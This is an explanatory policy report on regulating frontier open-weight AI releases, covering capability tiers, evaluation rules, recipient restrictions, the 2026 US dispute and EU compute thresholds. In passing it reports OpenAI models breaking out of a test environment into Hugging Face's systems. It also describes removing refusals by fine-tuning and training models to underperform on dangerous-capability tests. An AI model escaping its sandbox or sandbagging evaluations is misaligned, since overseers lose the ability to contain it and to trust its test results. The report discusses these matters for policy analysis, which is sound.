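# Governing the release of frontier AI weights by capability tier, evaluation evidence or recipient restriction

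## What a weight release decides, and three ways to decide it

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on openness in AI, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or change it, so the developer has to decide who gets them when training ends. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on computers they control, and customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. Other developers, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

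People often call open-weight models "open source", usually inaccurately. Most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which was guided by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries. Some also attach licences too restrictive to count as open source in the usual sense, as Meta does with its Llama models. The report lists seven levels of access, ranging from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all free to use without restriction. Between these are chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests to the model. The boundary that matters for release policy is the point at which outsiders can download the weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the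 line there because the developer's relationship to the model changes in kind.

For years, the question of whether to release weights concerned less capable models, because the models at the frontier, meaning the highest capability available at a given time, were closed. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put open models less than a year behind closed ones. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* later cited an estimate of about four months on average from the research institute Epoch AI.

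### What changes when the weights are public

A company that serves a model from its own computers can later tighten a filter, cut off a customer, watch for suspicious patterns of use or switch the model off. Governments can order or ask the company to take such steps. Gold (2026) reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, after the US Commerce Department placed an export control order on it in June 2026. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT 5.6, to a small number of approved partners. If either company had already published the weights, it could not have withdrawn the model or limited who used it.

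Published weights stay published. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and that does stop many casual users from finding it. It does nothing about copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. Repairs have the same problem: a company that hosts a model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only offer a new version and hope that people switch. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, call release "one-directional". A closed model can become open next month, but an open one can never become closed. So a developer who waits keeps both options, which is worth something whenever the risks are unclear. (Waiting has costs too, and they fall mostly on people outside the company.)

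The developer also cannot see abuse as it happens or trace an incident to a user afterwards, because requests do not pass through its computers. It cannot ensure that AI-generated text or video is labelled either, since whoever runs the model can remove the labels.

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with, say, a cyberattack. The weights encode this training, so someone who holds them can train the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. This can even happen by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) on ordinary, harmless data weakened the safeguards. A sturdier protection is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that this resists hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than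 defences added after training, though it may reduce some useful abilities.

Not everyone could remove the safeguards from a frontier model, because the largest models take a lot of hardware and skill to run, and even more to retrain. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But once one capable group has removed a model's safeguards, it can share the modified model, which would make misuse easier for everyone else.

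### What openness is good for

The case for publishing weights starts from the same facts. Zhang lists five properties of open-weight models, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, no way to rescind access and no way to monitor use. People worried about misuse will see the last two as hazards, but the same two properties give a hospital a reason to choose an open model if it does not want a supplier reading its records or withdrawing a model its systems depend on.

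Research is the most obvious beneficiary. Some work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs the parameters, which an API does not expose. Outsiders with the weights can check a developer's claims about a model's abilities and safety, and they can attack the model with the tools a real adversary would use. To repeat the training, they would also need the data and code. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*).

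Open weights affect competition because they let a company build on a leading model without paying the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train one. At Vercel, a platform that routes requests to many models, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Anthropic, whose models are closed, still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there.

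An organisation can run an open model on its own premises, so that sensitive data never leaves the building, or in places with poor internet connections. Developers can adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect. Organisations can also use a model made in another country without sending their data there. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, and told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved US-based providers (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

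The argument that open weights help defenders is the most contested, and it was tested in July 2026. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so its staff used open models they could run themselves, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). This is good evidence that defenders need capable models that will not refuse them, but weaker evidence for letting everyone download the weights, since a closed provider could have given Hugging Face a less restricted version. Attackers also benefit from open weights. Zhang points out that an attacker needs one successful exploit while a defender has to cover every route in, and cites early polling of experts suggesting that AI may favour offence, at least in the short term.

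Whether the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks depends on the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they may "in the case of models that are not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues repeat this judgement in a document about frontier models but omit the condition. The whole argument is about that condition, because somebody has to determine whether a given model is capable enough to be dangerous, and what follows if it is.

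### Three rules

A release rule takes some fact about a proposed release and turns it into a decision. Proposals differ in the fact they start from.

| Rule | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tier | A measure of what the model can do, or a proxy such as the amount of computing used to train it | A class, with the same duties or limits for every model in it |
| Evaluation evidence | Test results and analysis of the harm that this release would or would not make possible | A decision about this model: release, release on conditions, or no release |
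| Recipient restriction | The identity, purpose or country of whoever wants the weights | A yes or no for each recipient |

Under a tier rule, the regulator makes the difficult judgments in advance by setting a capability line, which it has to justify. Two models with the same score get the same treatment, even if one developer has filtered dangerous material out of the training data and the other has not. This makes sense only if capability, or the proxy used for it, tracks danger fairly closely. The developer has to show little more than which side of the line a model falls on, and usually has no obligations if it falls below. That makes the rule predictable and easy to administer, provided everyone can tell where the line is. A US testing framework of August 2026 applies to models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities on benchmarks, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).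 The article also relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that developers and the White House may disagree about what the phrase means.

An evidence rule postpones the judgement until there is a finished model to test. It depends on testers being able to find out, before release, what strangers will be able to do with the model after modifying it. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If Krueger is right, hard cases will mostly go against whichever side bears the burden of proof, so few frontier models will be released with open weights if developers must prove safety, and few will be stopped if governments must prove danger.

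People who favour evidence therefore disagree widely. In *Responsibility follows control*, on the site dri.es, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal argues for openness by default. On this view, a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. A block that merely moves the release to another country fails the second condition. Tse and colleagues lean the other way. They want warning thresholds set lower for an open-weight model than for a closed model with the same abilities, because the open-weight model loses the safeguards that a host would have supplied.

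A recipient rule can base access on who receives the model, regardless of what the model can do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in June that the government was approving access to GPT 5.6 "customer by customer", a clear example, though for a closed model. A public download of weights goes to everyone, including people who would fail the check, so a strict recipient rule excludes open release and can permit only a gated one, in which approved recipients get the files and promise not to share them. That assumes the gatekeeper can tell good recipients from bad and that none of the good ones leaks the files. Applicants normally have to show that they qualify, whereas under country restrictions the government names who is excluded and everyone else keeps access. Timing limits both versions. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight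 Models*, argues that developers lose control once weights are public and that export controls still work only at the right chokepoints.

The table separates these approaches for analysis, but almost every real proposal combines them. Many AI companies have published safety policies under which a model that crosses a capability threshold goes only to verified users, and one that crosses a higher threshold is not released to the public at all. Under such a policy, reaching a capability tier triggers a restriction on recipients, and tests show whether the model has reached that tier. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness based on a model's demonstrated safety. The tests themselves also depend on assumptions about recipients. Zhang's main complaint is that evaluators often don't say whom they are worried about, and a result that is reassuring about a lone novice may be worthless as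 evidence about a well-funded group. Separating the parts of a proposal is still useful because people who agree about one part often disagree about another.

### The dispute of July 2026

That is roughly what happened in Washington in the summer of 2026. In July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the US frontier. On July 20 Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US government were again trying to push American companies off Chinese open models, after colleagues wary of regulation had blocked such efforts the year before. The older ideas included a trade blacklist, a security advisory and a rule that US companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Later *New York Times* reporting, summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source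 pushes back contemplated White House bans*, added two more ideas, sanctions and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

Most of these were recipient restrictions. They depended on who would be using a model and which country it came from, so they would have covered a Chinese model with no dangerous abilities as readily as Kimi K3. They also came after publication, when the weights were already on computers all over the world.

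On July 24, Nvidia published the industry's answer, an open letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 signatories by August 3. The signatories argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers control over their own data and tools. They concede "real and distinct risks" because developers cannot control weights once they are released, and modified versions are hard to trace. But they say that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

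Treated as a rule, the letter's position is an evidence rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict release. If a laboratory test can count as having "demonstrated" a harm, the letter is compatible with checking models before release. But if the harm has to happen first, the rule is hard to reconcile with the signatories' own concession, because the weights will already have been released.

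Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in a statement on the company's website, saying that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calling those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argues that this danger doesn't depend on whether the model's weights are open, and that the most dangerous model might be trained in secret. His second worry is that models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will pursue harmful aims of their own. He thinks open weights can increase these risks, for the reasons already given. But he argues that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would do little to prevent such attacks, since the people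 planning them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei asked for three other things: tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, here without permission), and mandatory safety testing before release for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". The testing requirement combines a tier rule with an evidence rule. Only models above a capability threshold would have to be tested, which would exempt most start-ups and universities, and the results are supposed to determine whether openness adds risk.

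The two documents agree on more than the quarrel around them suggested. Both reject a ban, accept that a release is irreversible, and want targeted measures against illegitimate distillation. They disagree about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers, and gives biology as the example: a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other countermeasures take years to reach people. The letter bases its case for defence on cybersecurity, where a defender can patch software in days, so each side's example comes from a field that favours its argument. While the answer remains unknown, Amodei would have developers test models before release, whereas the letter's signatories would let publication go ahead unless someone can point to a harm.

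Amodei's statement acknowledges that the testing it proposes would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government taking part. Amodei thinks this may be possible, at least for biological weapons, where China has its own reasons to cooperate. Without China's participation, a testing law would bind American developers but would not cover the model that started the dispute.

Companies' positions tend to follow their commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips, and demand for them grows as people run more models. Replit, another signatory, builds its products on other companies' models and gains when those get cheaper. Anthropic has the opposite interest. It gets "substantially all" of its revenue from its AI tools, according to its stock market prospectus as reported by Hürriyet Daily News, so a free model that is nearly as good threatens its whole business. David Sacks, an outside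 White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI fits the pattern less well, because it sells closed models but signed anyway. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that dictates which models companies can offer, since it just had to work closely with officials before it could release its own.

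According to the *New York Times*, OpenAI and Anthropic are pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. That is hard to reconcile fully with Amodei's statement, although controls on chips and distillation do restrict Chinese rivals and may be part of what the officials meant.

Interests explain who signed what, but they are a poor guide to who is right. They do help in judging which arguments to discount. Amodei's case against a ban deserves some extra credit because it goes against Anthropic's interest. The statement admits that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition. The call for mandatory testing deserves no extra credit, because large companies can absorb the cost of tests more easily than small ones. The dri.es essay warns that rules only the largest labs can satisfy might protect them from competition without making anyone safer. Nvidia's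 enthusiasm for open models as a defensive tool should be discounted in the same way.

The administration backed off the bans. On August 4 it told AI companies that its new testing framework would exempt open-weight models, including Chinese ones. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, in The Straits Times, called the exemption a setback for Amodei. The framework is voluntary and covers closed models, although Xinhua's sources said open ones might face review later if their capabilities jumped. In November, Reuters reported that officials had still not restricted Chinese models and were considering requiring American companies to disclose their use. The US government therefore asks to see closed frontier models before release but not equally capable open-weight ones, even though only the closed models could be withdrawn afterwards.

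## Setting capability tiers

A regulator sorting AI models into capability tiers has to choose what to measure, where to draw the line, what crossing it triggers and how to update it. The choice of measure constrains the rest, because nobody can observe a model's overall capability. The regulator can use a proxy, such as the model's size or the amount of computing used to train it, or rely on its scores on particular tests.

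### What to measure

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why. General-purpose models do so many things that the Commission, the EU's executive, considers a precise list of qualifying capabilities unfeasible. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy.

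Parameter count is simpler still, since anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but it leaves out the training data. An annex to the guidelines lists a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and another with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The second model has six times as many parameters but took little more than half as much compute to train, so ranking the two by parameters would reverse their order by compute. A threshold based on parameters would also reward developers for training small models for longer.

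Leaderboards rank models by their scores on public tests or by users' votes. They cost a regulator almost nothing and at least reflect how a model performs, but they mostly measure usefulness rather than danger. A developer also can't know its model's rank in advance, because that depends on what competitors release. And developers can easily inflate their scores, as Meta did by using special versions of its Llama 4 models on benchmarks (Fortune, 2026).

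Direct tests of dangerous capability come closest to measuring what a regulator wants to know, such as whether a model can break into a defended computer network. They are also the most expensive option, because they need specialists, realistic test environments and sometimes trials with human participants. Nobody can run them until the model exists, and a developer who wants a low score can test half-heartedly. The Commission warned in 2025 that outside evaluators' methods might be inconsistent at first. If they are, two honest testers could put the same model in different tiers.

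| Measure | Cost | Predictability for the developer | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low | High: the developer can estimate it before training | Learn from a larger model's outputs, or shift spending to run time |
| Parameter count | Very low | High: the developer chooses it | Train a smaller model on more data |
| Leaderboard rank | Low | Low: it depends on competitors | Submit a special version, or train on similar questions |
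| Direct tests of dangerous capability | High | Low until the model exists | Test weakly, or train the model to do badly on the test |

Measuring compute costs less than testing a model, so regulators can use compute to choose which models to test and the test results to decide what happens next. This spares most small developers the cost of testing. The approach works only if few dangerous models fall below the compute threshold.

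### Estimating training compute

For the transformer models behind today's chatbots, a short formula gives a good estimate of the compute in the main training run:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many, another 4N. Each token therefore takes about 6N operations, so C is about 6ND.

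Take a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters whose developer trains it on 60 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (60 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and well below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Having trillions of parameters in total would not change this, because the calculation uses only the active ones.

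Many large models have this gap between active and total parameters. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The Commission's guidelines give the formula with total parameters, but only for dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. If the hypothetical model has 2 trillion total parameters, using that figure in the formula would give 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, forty times too much, and would wrongly place the model above California's line as well. Outsiders can work out N from the published files of an open-weight model, but not D, so a regulator still depends on the developer for that number.

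Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In its worked examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that in practice. At that rate, the hypothetical run would take about 10 million chip-hours, or three weeks on 20,000 chips. Moonshot can use about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba, according to The Straits Times, so the leading Chinese open-weight developers could probably carry out a run of this size.

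The formula covers only the main run, while the EU threshold applies to all compute that adds to a model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training text that a model has written). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, but safety tests and failed experiments do not. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. The hypothetical model would stay above the threshold with an error of that size in either direction, but a developer who honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ could be over it.

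### Why equal compute no longer means equal capability

Training compute was a better proxy for capability when developers built similar models in similar ways. Mixture-of-experts designs weaken the link because a model can store knowledge in all its parameters, while only the active ones add to its training compute. With 60 trillion training tokens, a model reaches the EU threshold at about 28 billion active parameters and California's at about 278 billion, however many experts it has. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore differ considerably in the knowledge they store.

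Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. The Commission counts the operations that a developer uses to generate private training data with a larger "parent" model, but not the compute used to train the parent. Suppose the parent has 500 billion active parameters and its developer trained it on 60 trillion tokens, using 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Generating text takes only 2N operations per token, since no parameters change, so generating a trillion tokens with the parent takes 10²⁴ FLOP. A smaller model trained on that text can pick up some of the parent's abilities, but its total includes only those 10²⁴ FLOP from the parent, less than 1 percent of the parent's training compute. If the parent belongs to another company, the smaller model's developer may not know N and would then have to guess how much compute generated the text.

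Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it work longer on each problem. In its announcement of Muse Spark, Meta reported that having several copies of the model collaborate in parallel on hard problems improved performance without much extra delay. Training compute doesn't measure these gains. With open weights, whoever runs the model decides how much computation to use on each problem, and a well-funded attacker may use more than the developer did in testing.

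Training is also getting more efficient. According to Fortune, Meta said it could match the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. If other developers managed the same, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU line, would match one that took more than 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the older method. Meta had reason to pick a flattering comparison for its own models, so the gain may well be smaller elsewhere. But even a much smaller gain, repeated every year, would allow increasingly capable models to stay under a fixed compute line.

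### What the EU line triggers

The EU uses two thresholds for training compute. The Commission's non-binding guidelines set the lower one at 10²³ FLOP. A model above it that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose. Its developer must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities" and so carries "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, which can be before training begins. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

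Open models are exempt from some requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need not supply the documentation for authorities or downstream companies, and those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the weights together with information on the model's architecture and use, make no money from the model, and let anyone use, change and redistribute it. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a licence fails this test if it restricts the model to research or non-commercial use, or requires companies with many users to obtain a separate licence.

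A developer loses the exemption if its model carries systemic risk. Publishing the weights therefore doesn't reduce the developer's duties for the models at issue here, including the hypothetical one at 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 when The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* said in September that, as a frontier model, it would be subject to the full set of duties under any licence.

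The Act does not forbid publishing the weights of a model above the threshold, but some of its duties fit open weights badly. Protecting weights against theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and a developer that cannot see how people use its model will learn of serious incidents mostly from the news. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but with open weights that would only stop further official downloads. That leaves evaluation and risk reduction before release, so for open weights the EU's tier mainly determines who must produce evidence.

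Developers can contest the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that their model is well behind the best. They carry the burden of proof, and their duties continue while the Commission decides. They cannot rely on safeguards to leave the tier, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk rather than as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute line if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This allows the Act to cover efficient and distilled models, but without the predictability that made compute attractive.

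People who modify a published model take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For the hypothetical model, that would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule exempts the thousands of companies that fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes, but it also exempts anyone who strips a model's refusals, because doing so takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

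The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). On August 29 the office sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety, security and outside evaluation. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. A July amendment to the Act postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but the law firm Steptoe notes that the duties for general-purpose models stayed in place. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

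### What California and Washington require

SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. All of them must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that sets their own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The law treats making a model available for others to copy or modify as a release, and it does not exempt open weights.

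California's SB 53 uses a compute threshold to define which models it covers, but leaves the capability thresholds to the companies. It contains no test that a model must pass before its developer may publish the weights. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but not for setting a lenient threshold. OpenAI presents SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as a harmonised approach on which Congress could build. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the company originally opposed SB 53 but has since pushed to toughen it.

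The US federal government chose to test models directly, and only for cyberattack capabilities. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to develop a classified benchmark and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that designation. Developers may ask whether a model they are building qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

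The order places the 30-day review period before the release to trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences, though the period is often described as coming before public release. The difference matters for open weights because a public download has no trusted-partner stage unless the developer adds one. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licence or clearance for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models, so a developer could decline the review and post its weights the same day.

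Classifying the benchmark makes it hard to game, since developers cannot train a model on tests they have never seen. It also keeps them from knowing the threshold. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that officials could widen or narrow the scope of the review without public notice. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU, whose criteria are public. A developer can work out its EU tier from its own records but has to ask officials for its tier in the United States.

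In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalised the framework at the beginning of August. The administration did not publish it, and the exemption for open-weight models is known only through the press. Bloomberg's report, carried by The Straits Times, relied on unnamed sources. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) separately cited three unnamed people familiar with the policy. They described open models as lower-cost software that did not yet match the best American products.

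If that is the reason for the exemption, it is a poor one, because a capability threshold already leaves out weak models. An exemption for open weights matters only when an open model is strong enough to cross the threshold. Better reasons may be that a voluntary programme cannot compel Moonshot to submit a model, and that reviewing only American open models would burden the US companies that officials say they want to support. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had warned in July that gaps could appear if major developers declined to take part or if the criteria for covered models were too narrow. The exemption creates the second kind of gap.

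Thresholds also appear in export rules, such as the US classification 4E091 and China's three threshold tests. Some proposals use tiers to determine who may have access.

### A developer's own tiers

Meta is a useful comparison because it has published open weights for years and has written down what would stop it from doing so. The second and latest version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* came out in April 2026 and covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. In each area, Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, describes scenarios that could lead to them and asks how much a model would contribute.

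Meta rates a model "moderate or lower", and may release it, if it could not contribute substantially to any of the scenarios. A model is "high" if its release could contribute substantially to one. It is "critical" if continued development alone could do so, or if release would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta commits to releasing a model rated above moderate only after testing safeguards that bring the risk back down. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign the rating.

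For cyberattacks, Meta's framework sets a numerical threshold. Testers first give the model ten attempts at each of a series of simple hacking challenges, which have a single target and few defences. A challenge counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the model solves less than 75 percent of the challenges in each category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. This threshold is sensitive, because a model that succeeds in only 13 percent of its independent attempts at a challenge has a 75 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten. A model that reaches 75 percent in any category gets a provisional "high" rating and goes on to harder tests. The rating becomes final if, for example, the model breaks through a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off any alarms.

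Unlike the government tiers, Meta's rating depends on how the company plans to release the model. For open weights, testers also have to consider attackers who can retrain the model, and they train it in the dangerous field themselves to estimate the most it could do. The same model can therefore be rated moderate as a hosted service and high as a download, which seems right because a download lets an attacker do more. An earlier rating for a hosted model also does not settle whether to release its weights later. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, the company's assistant. According to Fortune (2026), Meta announced in August that it would publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's framework requires it to update its assessment when a closed model becomes open.

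The framework is weaker on what would justify lowering a high rating. Its example is a biological test on which a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time under each typical type of attack. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to more than half of the requests in an attack and still meet the standard, although Meta says it may demand more where the danger is greater. For open weights, refusal rates are weak evidence of safety because users can remove the refusals. Meta does require safeguards to withstand attackers who can retrain the model. If enforced strictly, that requirement would keep almost any high-rated model closed, unless the developer had kept the dangerous knowledge out of it.

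Meta's tiers are better targeted than a compute threshold, but they bind Meta only as far as it chooses. Meta writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides on the result and gains from the release. It can also rewrite the framework, which it reviews at least once a year. SB 53 adds some outside pressure by requiring the large developers it covers to publish and explain changes to their frameworks.

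### Keeping the line up to date

The main argument for tiers is predictability, and the EU's compute threshold provides it at first. A company knows roughly how much compute it will use before it spends the money, so it can plan for the extra duties or train a smaller model. No test of dangerous capability allows this kind of planning. But the company also needs to know that the threshold won't change, and lawmakers set this one in 2023, so it may.

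By April 2026, tens of models were about to cross the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had reported the previous summer that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, which would lighten the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, together with a way for developers to rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold is systemic. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) later described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities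 for 2026.

The compute threshold is outdated in two opposite ways. It is too low to pick out only the few most advanced models, because ordinary models now use that much compute. It is too high to catch every model with the capabilities that worried lawmakers in 2023, because developers can now reach those capabilities with less. No single number can fix both problems. Companies have a strong interest in a higher threshold, and few organised groups are asking for a lower one, so political pressure will probably push it up.

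The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks without amending the Act. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, presents such flexibility as deliberate and points out that lawmakers left the detailed duties to a code of practice for the same reason. The record on the threshold suggests that a power to update is worth little if nobody uses it. California's technology department is to recommend new definitions each year from 2027, but legislators would have to adopt them. US federal agencies can revise their classified threshold at any time. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, told a conference in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. That is an exaggeration, and developers can rely less on a threshold that an authority can change quickly.

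Another option is to define the tier relative to the most advanced models, so that the threshold moves automatically as they improve. The EU does this by legally defining high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission states that this level is not fixed and that it expects it to rise. Crossing the compute threshold of 10²⁵ creates only a presumption that a model has such capabilities. If a model crossed that threshold but has clearly fallen behind, its developer can argue that it no longer belongs in the tier. If the Commission agrees, an open model can regain its exemption.

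A model does not become less dangerous when somebody releases a better one, so a line that moves with the frontier can end up exempting dangerous models. Suppose the best models first become able to help with a serious attack at time T, and the line always stays k months behind the frontier. A model with exactly that ability is above the line at T. By T + k it is below the line, and anyone may publish it without extra duties, although it can do as much harm as before. Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones. If that is right, a typical open model would never be above the line when k is less than four months. The rule would still cover the leading closed models, but the models that developers could freely publish would keep getting more dangerous.

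Supporters of a moving line reasonably answer that once several models can do something, one more adds less risk, and defenders have had k months to prepare. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, speaks of a "defenders window", a limited period in which the newest models can help protect important systems before attackers get comparable tools. That window may be long enough for software flaws, if defenders install the patches. The argument is much less convincing for biological weapons because, as Amodei points out, vaccines take years.

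It would therefore make sense to let the threshold move where defenders can catch up and keep it fixed where they cannot. The fixed threshold would have to be a level of danger, since the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year. Meta's framework comes close to this. It compares the cost and time of an attack with what would be feasible without advanced AI, so the standard does not loosen merely because competitors have released dangerous models. Individual tests still go out of date as models master them, but Meta can replace a test and keep checking for the same outcome. This approach is less predictable for developers, who may learn only after months of expensive training that they cannot publish the weights.

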